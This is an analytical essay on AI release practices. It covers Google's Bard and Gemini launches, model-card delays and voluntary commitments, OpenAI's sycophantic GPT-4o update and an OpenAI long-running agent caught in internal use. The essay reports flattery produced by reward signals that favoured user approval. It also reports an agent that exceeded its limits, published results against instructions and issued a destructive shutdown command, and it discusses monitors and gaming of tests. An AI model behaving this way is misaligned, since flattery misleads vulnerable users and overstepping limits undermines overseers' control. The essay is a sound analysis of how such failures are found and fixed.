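In *What's ahead for Bard*, Hsiao (2023) announced the May expansion. She wrote that Google had received "quite a bit of feedback" and adapted quickly, and that it would keep to its AI Principles as it expanded. She did not say how many people had used Bard, how often they had reported errors, or whether prompts that had worked in April still worked.

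Google had also just moved Bard from LaMDA to PaLM 2, which it called far more capable. For most of the first seven weeks, then, users had been testing a model that Google was about to replace. Google could still use what it had learned from them about buttons and popular uses, such as help with computer code. But their reports of false or biased answers were much less useful for judging PaLM 2. The new model was probably more accurate, and Google did publish evaluations of it. Google could still have tested PaLM 2 in the first stage by keeping the waitlist for another month or two.

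The European Union was the main exception to the May expansion. Google told its lead EU privacy regulator, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, that it planned to launch Bard in the EU in June. The commission said it had seen neither a detailed briefing nor a data protection impact assessment, Silicon Republic reported. EU law requires companies to write such an assessment before processing personal data in ways likely to put people's rights at high risk. The commission sent Google detailed questions, and Google paused the launch.

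Bard opened in the EU on 13 July. Graham Doyle, the deputy commissioner, told The Irish Times (2023) that Google had made changes, mainly to tell users more and give them more control. Bard now had clearer notices about how it used and stored data, and people could refuse to let Google's reviewers read their conversations. Google also agreed to review Bard after three months and report to the commission. It had reportedly already given regulators an impact assessment, though CPO Magazine noted that the public could not see it.

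The United Kingdom had no such delay. Bard launched there in March, and the British data regulator was still requesting basic documents almost three months later. In a letter to Google on 15 June, the regulator asked for any impact assessments of Bard, the sources of personal data in PaLM 2, the number of complaints from people in Britain, and any assessment of how likely children were to use the service (ICO, 2023). The letter mentions earlier discussions, so the regulator may already have known some of this.

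The same privacy principle and much the same privacy law applied in both places, but the Irish regulator asked its questions before the launch, and Google waited for the answers. This is the only step in Bard's release where outsiders could see a finding delay the next stage, and the finding came from a regulator rather than from users. But the commission dealt with personal data, and nothing in its public statements suggests that it looked at whether Bard gave safe advice about diving.

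In September 2024 the Data Protection Commission (2024) opened an inquiry into whether Google was required to assess the risks to Europeans' personal data before it developed PaLM 2, and whether it had done so. By then Google had already replaced PaLM 2, which had powered Bard for European users for several months.

Doubts inside Google also continued after the wide release. In October 2023, *Google insiders are slamming Bard for not being worth it* (Alba, 2023) described an invitation-only chat group for heavy users of Bard, where Google's own product managers, designers and engineers were debating what Bard was useful for. Some questioned whether it was worth the enormous resources going into it.

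In December, Google moved Bard to Gemini Pro and tried out a system card, a kind of model card that describes the whole product for non-specialists. The card was a useful step, but Google published it nine months after Bard's first public users arrived and seven months after removing the waitlist.

Google stopped calling its chatbot an experiment when it changed the name from Bard to Gemini. *Bard becomes Gemini* (Hsiao, 2024) announced the new name and a paid version, at $19.99 a month, which ran on Google's largest model. Hsiao again cited the AI Principles, but she also gave more evidence. Outsiders had attacked the new version before its launch, and raters who did not know which chatbot they were judging had preferred it to the leading alternatives. Those ratings do not establish that its answers were accurate, because people can prefer answers that are confident but wrong. Hsiao did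 not say what Google had learned that made Gemini a finished product rather than an experiment. By May 2026, Google was reporting 900 million regular users, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026).

### Safeguards, competition and the same principles

Google cited the same principles, in the same wording, when it kept Meena and LaMDA from the public and when it released Bard. The principles let the company weigh benefits against risks, so a new estimate of either would justify a new decision. The known risks had not changed much. Before Bard's launch, Gennai's team had recorded that chatbots could spread falsehoods, hurt people who became attached to them and help with mass harassment. Google had held back Meena over similar safety concerns.

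The seventh principle offers a less obvious justification for releasing Bard. In it, Google promised to consider whether a technology "is unique or more generally available". In 2020 a chatbot like Meena was nearly unique, and releasing it would have given people something new to misuse. By March 2023 anyone could use ChatGPT, so withholding Bard would have prevented much less harm. On this reading, a competitor's launch can legitimately change what the principles permit. But Google also promised under the same principle to consider scale, and it could reach more people than almost any other company. The reasoning is also risky if every developer adopts it, because each launch makes the next one easier to justify.

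Google's executives preferred to attribute the change to the state of the technology. John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, said in February 2023 that Google had hesitated because it "didn't think it was really ready for a product yet", according to ITPro's *Google’s latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered*. At a later antitrust trial, Elizabeth Reid, a Google vice-president, denied that the company had rushed Bard out because of Microsoft. She testified that the technology made mistakes and "that's why we've been hesitant to put it forward". The mistakes explain why Google hesitated, but not why it then released Bard, which was still making them at launch.

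Better safeguards do not seem to explain Google's decision to release Bard. If they were the reason, Google would probably have kept its standards fixed until the chatbot improved enough to meet them. LaMDA had improved, and the cap on exchanges and the limits on its use of "I" were sensible additions. But Gennai was discussing a lower standard for fairness in December, and the reviewers still thought in March that Bard was not ready.

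The evidence for competition as a motive is stronger. Google announced Bard a day before Microsoft's event. Quartz reported that Google had given its team 100 days to build a rival to ChatGPT, and Hsiao described the instruction as "quality over speed, but fast". Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told the executives who reviewed advanced technology that releasing AI was now the company's priority. In a recorded account of the meeting, Gennai summarized Walker's message as "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Google was probably more concerned about losing search users to another company's chatbot than about immediate revenue. Hsiao and Collins said at the launch that they had not yet found a way to make money from Bard, according to Coinlive.

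Google seems to have launched Bard because of its competitors, but limited it because of the risks to users and to its own reputation. A company that cared only about catching up would hardly have limited conversations or made its chatbot as dull as Bard often was. A reviewer for Fortune (2023) found Bard "deliberately tame" most of the time.

Most of those limits required no new technology. Google had run a waitlist and restricted conversations in AI Test Kitchen in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. It could have offered a small group of volunteers a capped chatbot with a warning in 2020, when its leaders rejected the Meena team's request for a limited release.

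## Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental and the missing model card

Google stopped calling its chatbot an experiment when Bard became Gemini, but it kept using the label for new models. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, which it said led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Anyone could use it free of charge. Google had promised governments that it would publish a model card, but it released the model without one and nine days later justified the delay by saying the release was experimental. The same label had earlier given Google's own reviewers less influence over Bard.

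### Three promises without a deadline

Google had accepted three sets of voluntary commitments on reporting. The first, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), came from a meeting with the Biden administration in July 2023. That October, Google agreed to follow the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. In May 2024 it joined the Seoul commitments. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has a copy of them, titled *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

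| Commitment | Wording on reports | What it covers | When a report is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope" | Models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" | No date |
| G7 code, October 2023 | "publishing transparency reports containing meaningful information for all new significant releases" | "the most advanced AI systems" | No date, but reports should be "kept up-to-date" |
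| Seoul, May 2024 | "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" | Models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" | No date |

The Seoul signatories also agreed to assess a model's risks "before deploying that model or system" and to consider results from outside evaluators "as appropriate". Under paragraph VIII, they had to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" took part in assessing the risks.

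None of the texts gives a date, so on a literal reading Google could publish a report months after a launch and still keep its word. The White House document comes closest to setting a deadline. Its introduction gives companies a duty to make sure that products are safe "before introducing them to the public", and this duty includes making the results of their assessments public. That suggests that the results are due before launch. But the numbered commitment on reports, which is the part companies would expect to follow to the letter, doesn't repeat the point.

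The reports' purpose is a better argument for publishing them on time. According to the White House text, users should understand the known abilities and limits of the systems they use. A report published three weeks after the product's release can't inform the people who use it during those weeks.

None of the commitments exempts experimental products. The White House and G7 texts both attach the duty to "releases". The G7 code calls for the results of attacks that test a system's fitness for "moving beyond the development stage", so Google could argue that an experimental model is still at that stage. That would be an odd reading for a product that anyone could use, and Google does not seem to have argued it.

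### From the release to the lawmakers' letter

The dates below come from reporting by TIME and Fortune and from *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development.

| Date in 2025 | Days since release | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Google releases the model without a card |
| 2 April | 8 | Google tells Fortune that it tested the model before release and that documents are "forthcoming" |
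| 3 April | 9 | Google explains that the release is experimental |
| 16 April | 22 | Google publishes a short card |
| 28 April | 34 | Google replaces it with a 17-page version |
| Late June | About 94 | Google publishes a longer report |
| 29 August | 157 | Lawmakers publish their letter |

On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, explained the missing model card to TechCrunch. She said that Google had already run safety tests, and that an experimental release was meant to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it before the production launch, when Google would publish a card. But TIME reported that days earlier, Google had given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. Google had written on X, "We want to get our most intelligent model into more people's hands asap."

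*Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) gives the first card's length as six pages, while TIME gives it as eight. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called the card "meager" and pointed out that it lacked key results, such as those from attempts to extract instructions for biological weapons. He suggested that Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, or that it might have finished them and adopted a policy of withholding the results until every user had the model.

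Eight of the longer card's 17 pages dealt with severe risks and half a page with outside evaluations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The card also reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached Google's alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks, which would have been useful to know in March. Google sets these thresholds well below its "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached the critical level for cyberattacks. On one set of hacking challenges, it solved 75 of 76 easy tasks, 10 of 13 medium ones and one of 13 hard ones. Google said it would respond by testing models more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

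These details are in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), as updated on 9 May. The card is also relevant to Bankston's first explanation. Google wrote that its tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, "gave us confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach" the critical levels. The alert thresholds exist partly to support such predictions. If one model stays below them, Google assumes that any model it develops before the next round of tests will stay below the critical levels. A company working this way could release a model based on its predecessor's results and finish the severe-risk tests afterwards.

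Google's statements to the press don't rule this out. The statement Fortune quoted in April listed "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" among the tests done before release. The card uses both terms mainly for checks against Google's content policies, such as those on hate speech and child safety, and covers the severe-risk tests in a separate section. Google may well have completed those before 25 March too, but without a dated report published on the day, nobody outside the company could tell whether it had.

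### The model's maturity and the public's exposure

Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google on 29 August of breaking the Seoul commitments, and their number later grew to 63. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, argues that calling a model experimental does not change a company's obligations. The signatories wrote that if anyone on the internet can use a frontier model, Google has "deployed" it "in every meaningful sense".

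Doshi used "experimental" to describe a model that Google was still improving, while the lawmakers cared about how many people could use it. A model can be both unfinished and available to an enormous number of people, so the dispute is over which of these facts should decide when a safety report is due.

The label was unreliable even as a description of maturity. When Google published the first card on 16 April, it called the model a "Preview", although PauseAI describes it as essentially the same model as the experimental one. In May Google released an updated model as "Preview" and went back to calling the March model "Experimental" in the card. The May model had the more mature label but did not do better on every test. It scored higher than the March model on writing computer code (75.6% against 70.4%) but slightly lower on factual questions (50.8% against 52.9%) and competition mathematics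 (83.0% against 86.7%).

A model can also keep the experimental label permanently. Google DeepMind notes in a footnote to its *Model cards* list that it released Gemini 2.0 Pro "as an experimental model only", and the list has no card for it. Under the policy Doshi described, Google has to publish a card only when a model launches in production, so a model that never reaches that stage never needs one, however many people use it. Google did publish some of Gemini 2.0 Pro's test results for comparison in its successor's card.

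According to the May card, Google's internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the test data and "made release decisions". If the evidence was complete enough for the council to approve the release, Google could presumably have published a summary of it at the same time.

Google's defence has some merit. It said it had tested the model, needed feedback, and would publish the documents later, which it did. A card for an unfinished model also goes out of date quickly, and preparing one takes time from the people who run the tests. If every card had to appear on launch day, some companies would probably rush their evaluations.

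But the need for feedback explains only why Google released the model, not why it withheld the card. OpenAI had published a list of ChatGPT's known faults on the day it asked for feedback, and Google had done something similar, though briefer, with Bard. Keeping a card up to date also seems manageable. In May Google put the old and new models in adjacent columns of the same card and repeated only some of its cybersecurity tests. Google would not have had to rush either, because the lawmakers asked for "a specific timeline" rather than same-day publication. A promise to publish within two weeks of any public release would have met that request.

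The case for publishing a model card early is stronger when the model is immature, because users are more likely to run into faults that the company already knows about. To justify delaying the card on the grounds that the model was "experimental", Google needed to keep the release small. A few thousand volunteers who knew what they were testing could reasonably have waited for the card. Releasing the model to all free users made that justification much weaker.

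Google very likely did some checks on the model before releasing it, but some critics overstated their case with comparisons that imply it did none. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and one of the signatories, compared Google to a carmaker that asks the public to report back when the brakes fail. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute also drew a comparison with cars and planes, as Nolan and Kahn (2025) report in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. A closer comparison would be a carmaker that runs crash tests, puts the car on sale and publishes the results a month later.

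### Which promises Google broke

Google called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate". It has a fair case on the White House and G7 commitments, because it did publish a model card and neither text sets a deadline. The first card probably fell short of the White House commitment, which calls for the results of adversarial testing, but the 28 April version fixed at least part of this. It seems more accurate to say that Google was late than that it broke these two commitments.

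The Seoul commitment to assess risks before deployment is harder to judge. Google had plainly done some assessment. But it did not give the model to the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, until after the public release on 25 March, although the institute had evaluated earlier generations of Gemini. This was within the letter of the commitment, because the words "as appropriate" let the company choose its outside evaluators. However, evaluators who first see a model after its release cannot influence the decision to release it. PauseAI's accusation that Google violated the "spirit" of the commitment seems about right.

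Google's clearest failure was on paragraph VIII, which asks companies to say how governments are involved, "if at all". In April Fortune asked whether the British or American institute had evaluated the model, and Google did not answer. The updated card referred to "third-party external testers" without naming them. Google answered only in August, when it told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK institute after release, and with Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google could have kept the commitment in March by saying that no government body had tested the model yet, which would have been embarrassing but would not have revealed a trade secret.

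Other companies did as badly as Google or worse. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after launch, the same delay as Google's, and xAI had still published none for Grok 4 by late August. OpenAI declined to write a report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", so "experimental" is one of several labels that can be used to excuse a missing report. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said his group had focused on Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. He wanted "real regulation" instead of pledges, and some legislatures have since required such reports.

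After the letter, a spokesperson told Nolan that Google stood by its testing and reporting and was meeting its commitments (*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, 2025). The statement Nolan quoted gave no timeline for future reports.

### The AI Principles of February 2025

Google rewrote its AI Principles the month before it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. It replaced the seven objectives and four exclusions of 2018 with three headings, which Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) lists as bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative partnership.

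Most of the attention went to Google's removal of the exclusions, which had ruled out weapons among other uses. Google now says it will use due diligence to align its work with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls this wording "almost meaningless". The criticism is harsh but identifies a real change, because critics once had only to show that a product belonged to a forbidden category, and Google can now answer that it considered the problem carefully.

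The change matters less for chat assistants, because hardly any fell into those categories. Google kept a version of the general test it had applied to LaMDA and Bard, that "the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". A critic who disputes a release still has to argue with Google's own estimate of the benefits and risks, and Google still doesn't say how it makes that estimate.

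The new text does make a release somewhat harder to contest. Someone complaining about a missing safety report could have quoted the old objective of accountability to people, but "responsible development" is broader and harder to cite against a specific omission. The new text also makes "bold innovation" a principle. Google's 2018 objectives mostly described how to build AI with care, whereas releasing a powerful model quickly can now count as following the principles. Google can therefore find some support in them whether it releases a model or holds it back.

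The lawmakers' letter doesn't mention Google's AI Principles. The lawmakers relied instead on the Seoul commitments, which use verbs such as "assess" and "explain" for actions that an outsider can check. Google wrote in the Gemini 2.5 Pro card that its evaluations "align with Google's AI Principles", a claim that would be very difficult to prove or disprove.

Google also had lower-level rules that were easier to check than its principles. In the same 2025 report, it gave the example that an application that generates sound or video must include a tool for tracing its output, such as Google's SynthID watermark. A reviewer can tell whether the watermark is there. Google also wrote that it published model cards for its most capable models, but it set no deadline for publishing them. A rule requiring each model's card to be published before the model's public release would have been as easy to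 check as the watermark rule, and would have prevented the dispute.

### Launch reviews and reports since Gemini 3

A year later, Google's *Progress Report* (2026) described the company's reviews in more detail. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. Applications built on the models go through a separate process, which includes risk reviews by a central group of experts. An AGI Futures Council, made up of Google's senior managers and members of its parent company's board, advises on longer-term risks but does not approve individual launches.

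This is clearer than what outsiders knew about Bard's launch, when employees said that most ethics reviews were voluntary. But it only describes who decides, and Google did not say which results would lead the forum to refuse a model. *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) called the AI Principles "north star standards" for Google's research, products and business decisions, which suggests a direction to follow but not when to stop.

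Google has become much better at publishing safety documents. It published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the month it released the model, and said that a report on severe risks accompanied the launch. The UK AI Security Institute had early access this time, and Google named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the independent evaluators. With Gemini 3, Google therefore addressed most of the lawmakers' complaints within three months of their letter. It is hard to say whether the letter caused this, because companies were also preparing for new legal duties.

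Google's model cards have since kept up with a much faster release schedule. Google released four of its smaller Flash models in 106 days (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*). The dates on their cards also span 106 days, from 19 May to 2 September 2026, the day Google launched Gemini 3.8 Flash. This is good evidence that cards now appear at or near launch, but not proof, because Google's list gives only the date of each card's latest update. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that date is 27 June 2025, so the list doesn't show that the model went 22 days without a card.

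Google announced its next flagship model on 30 September 2026 in Kavukcuoglu (2026), *Gemini 4 Argon*, which described it as "rolling out soon". Developers, businesses, scientists and consumers all got access on 13 October. The model card has the same date, as does Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, a safety post published two hours after the launch post. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) came out that month, with sections on independent outside testing and on whether the model deliberately underperforms in tests.

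Publishing safety documents on the day of release gives users the information when they need it, and Google's main failing in March 2025 was not doing so. But same-day publication gives outsiders no time to object before the public has the model. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon 13 days before releasing it and could have published the safety documents then, when a serious criticism might still have delayed the launch.

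## Two OpenAI models whose faults appeared only in use

A safety report, however promptly published, can cover only the faults the developer has found. OpenAI has written detailed accounts of two models whose faults its tests missed. One was an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI released the update to all ChatGPT users in April 2025 and withdrew it within days. The other was a model built for long tasks, which misbehaved in 2026 while only a limited group inside OpenAI was using it.

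### The flattering update

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was praising them excessively. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

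Researchers call this fault sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model single-mindedly pursues human approval and may shape its answers to please the people rating them without improving the answers. Compliments are the mildest form. OpenAI said that the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI already had a rule against this in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. As Fortune pointed out, the assistant was supposed to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". This rule is far more specific than most published AI principles, and a tester could check a reply against it. But OpenAI's launch process had not included such a check.

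### What each check showed

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks an update to ChatGPT had to go through. The last was an A/B test, in which the company gave some users the new version, kept others on the old one, and compared how the two groups responded.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, conversation and personality | Generally good |
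| Expert testers | How the model came across in conversation with experienced staff | Something "felt" slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly help for malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users liked it |

The safety tests could block a launch, but they were mainly designed to detect deliberate misuse, which doesn't include wanting to hear that a bad plan is brilliant. OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, but it used those results more to track progress than to decide whether to launch. It had researchers working on emotional reliance and had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", yet no test in the launch process measured flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

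OpenAI says that its expert testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version, known internally as HH, was too eager to validate users and keep conversations going, and that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. The accounts could both be true if this discussion took place outside the formal testing, but the warning sounds vaguer in OpenAI's account.

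The two accounts also differ on the order of events. OpenAI lists the expert testers before the A/B test, while the Times puts the tone team's check after it. If the Times is right, the testers were arguing against a version that had already done well with real users, so their unease would have been much easier to dismiss.

OpenAI considered withholding the update because of the testers' impressions but decided to launch, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the A/B test over the testers. In OpenAI's defence, a few people's sense that something is off is hard to act on, and a company that stopped for every such feeling would release very little. But OpenAI could have delayed the launch by a week to build a test for what the testers had sensed, for example by giving the old and new versions 100 bad business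 plans and counting how many each one praised.

### How good ratings can reward the fault

The update flattered people partly because OpenAI had trained it on what people liked. In post-training, OpenAI uses reward signals to score the model's replies for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT.

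The weight given to each signal can decide which reply wins. Suppose a user describes a poor plan to quit a job. A candid reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for expected approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If quality makes up 80% of the total, the candid reply wins by 0.74 to 0.58. If the two count equally, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.65, and the model learns to write more like it. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the user rates the reply before finding out how the plan turns out. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback.

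OpenAI's fuller account describes several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone. Together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

The A/B test could hardly have caught this, because it measured much the same thing as the new signal. OpenAI compared thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to write replies that people like should do well on these measures. According to four employees, people preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. Adding more users would not have helped, and would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

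### Withdrawn in days, but not entirely

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could make this fast response only because it hosted the model.

But the restored version, released in late March and known as GG, was sycophantic too. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT annoyingly sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have undone improvements in mathematics, science and coding, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. In March, Altman and other executives had already received strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress,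 so it could not tell how common this was.

The worst version was therefore in full use for only a few days, but a milder form of the fault probably lasted until OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default in August. HH was easy to catch because its replies were ridiculous and people posted them to make fun of them. Complaints are less likely to reveal milder flattery, since the people most affected by it may enjoy it.

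The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The April update was available too briefly to explain all of these cases, and a newspaper's collection of cases can't establish how often ChatGPT caused a crisis rather than accompanied one. Still, the cases suggest that the flattery was more than irritating. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even if only a very small share were vulnerable, that was a large number of people.

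### What OpenAI promised, and what it did later

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to test models for sycophancy before launch and to treat problems with their behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch. It said it would block a launch on testers' judgement "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also planned, in some cases, an "alpha" stage in which users who had opted in would try a model and comment on it before launch. It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had not done so in April because it expected the change to be small.

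The evidence is strongest for OpenAI's promise to test for sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. Some improvement was to be expected, because OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5. The results from real conversations are more persuasive. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI did not say how common it had been with GPT-4o, but it was now using A/B tests to check for sycophancy as well as user approval.

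OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which accompanied an October 2025 update, introduced a test set for a related problem, emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the assistant. By September 2026 the company was also testing for it in long simulated conversations, where the simulated user responds to what the model has just written. Testing long conversations is sensible because reliance, like Bing's hostility, can build up over many exchanges. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports better results for that model than for its predecessor.

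Another method might have caught the flattery before launch. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, removing the old model's last reply and having the new model write a replacement. The company can then look for faults in ordinary conversations before users see the model. Flattery as common as HH's would presumably have shown up in such a sample if somebody had looked for it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of bad behaviour, including emotional reliance but not flattery.

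The method also forecasts some faults much better than others. Its typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5. For emotional reliance in GPT-5.4, however, the researchers forecast 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies and later observed 32.1. The previous model's rate had been 12.6, so they expected a slight improvement, but the rate more than doubled. Regenerating one reply at a time may be a poor way to study a user's relationship with a model, although preliminary experiments with several turns did not improve the estimates much.

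The other promises are harder to check. There is no clear public record of OpenAI running the alpha stage. The company now announces fairly small changes, but the October 2026 entry for GPT-6 Pro in its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) lists faster responses and other improvements without mentioning any limitations. It is also hard for outsiders to know whether a tester's unease would now stop an update that users liked. The commercial pressure hasn't gone away. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Daily return visits were one of the measures on which HH had done so well.

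### The long-running model

The second model was built to work on its own for very long periods. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use inside the company and found that the model sometimes took unauthorised actions that had not shown up in the existing tests.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) attributes the failures largely to the model's persistence. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes exceeded its limits. In one case it posted its results on a public website, although it had been told to report them only inside the company.

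The existing safeguards were poorly suited to such a model because they mostly checked one action at a time. Over hours or days, a model can take many steps that each look acceptable but together lead to something its user would never have approved. OpenAI's tests had the same weakness because they were designed for models that worked on shorter tasks. The company also found that its models retained their instructions less well as a task went on.

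OpenAI paused access. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to retain its instructions, and made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done. It also added a monitor that follows the full sequence of actions and can halt the work until the user reviews it. OpenAI tested these changes by recreating a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks before it published its account.

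This is reasonable evidence that OpenAI had dealt with the failures it knew about, but weaker evidence about new ones. OpenAI gave no figures for how many actions the safeguards caught or missed, and "low severity" was its own judgement. One missed action was a command that would have shut down every program the model had permission to stop, and it did no damage only because it timed out.

### Whether the second case supports wider releases

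| | GPT-4o update, 2025 | Long-running model, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had access | ChatGPT's users, about 500 million a week | A limited group inside OpenAI, of unpublished size |
| How the fault came to light | Users' complaints and OpenAI's checks after launch | Monitored internal use |
| Time taken to notice | About two days after the full release | Not published |
| Immediate response | Return to an earlier version | Pause in access |
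| Repeatable test | Published results in August, over three months later | Built from the failures before access resumed |

The two cases differ most in how many people the fault could reach. Without a date for the first failure, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company noticed the second fault sooner. The order of the repairs also differed. In 2025 OpenAI put a sycophantic version back into general use before it had a finished test for sycophancy, whereas in 2026 it tested the long-running model against the known failures before giving anyone access again.

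A test built from past failures can mislead if the model learns to avoid only those failures. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, suggests this may have happened with GPT-6 Astra, a later model. In a test modelled on an earlier incident, Astra's predecessor took a forbidden shortcut 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. In realistic office tasks under the default settings, the rate of bad outcomes fell only from 8.0% to 3.0%. However, OpenAI says it did not train Astra specifically for the shortcut test. The office rate also fell further, from 18.8% to 3.4%, without an added instruction about when to ask permission. The critic's explanation is possible, but these figures don't establish it.

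OpenAI concluded that the experience with the long-running model "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The case supports starting with limited access, watching closely and being able to stop. But OpenAI learned what it needed to know without releasing the model to the public, so the case is very weak evidence for public release as a way of finding faults. It fits at least as well with the view that a powerful model should spend longer inside the company first.

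OpenAI has since moved in that direction. In August 2026 it paused parts of its work on Astra, and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) concluded that developers may have to slow down when unexpected behaviour emerges. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra had to pass a set of alignment tests before staff could use it, then went through a period of restricted use before becoming more widely available inside the company as a coding agent. OpenAI also introduced these controls because of Astra's hacking abilities and a separate incident involving the website Hugging Face, so the long-running model was probably only part of the reason for them.

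It makes sense to test a model before using it internally, because internal use is also risky. Staff may give the model access to valuable systems, and its actions can have effects outside the company. When the long-running model published its results, OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but outsiders had already seen and used the work.

A longer internal stage would also have done less for GPT-4o. OpenAI released the update even though its staff had noticed that something was wrong. Even if managers had listened, employees testing a chatbot at work are unlikely to use it like someone who talks to it every night out of loneliness. A long period of monitored internal use seems right for an agent that acts on computer systems. OpenAI also needs to test changes to a chatbot's personality with outsiders who know they are trying something unfinished, in numbers small enough for its staff to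 read their conversations and ask how the advice turned out. The alpha stage it proposed in 2025 could have provided this testing.

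## Restricted previews of Claude and GPT models in 2026

OpenAI found the faults in its long-running model without letting outsiders use it. In April 2026 Anthropic took a middle course between internal testing and public release, giving another powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, to only about 50 selected organisations. Anthropic restricted the model because it was extremely good at finding flaws in software and working out how to attack them, not because of doubts about its quality.

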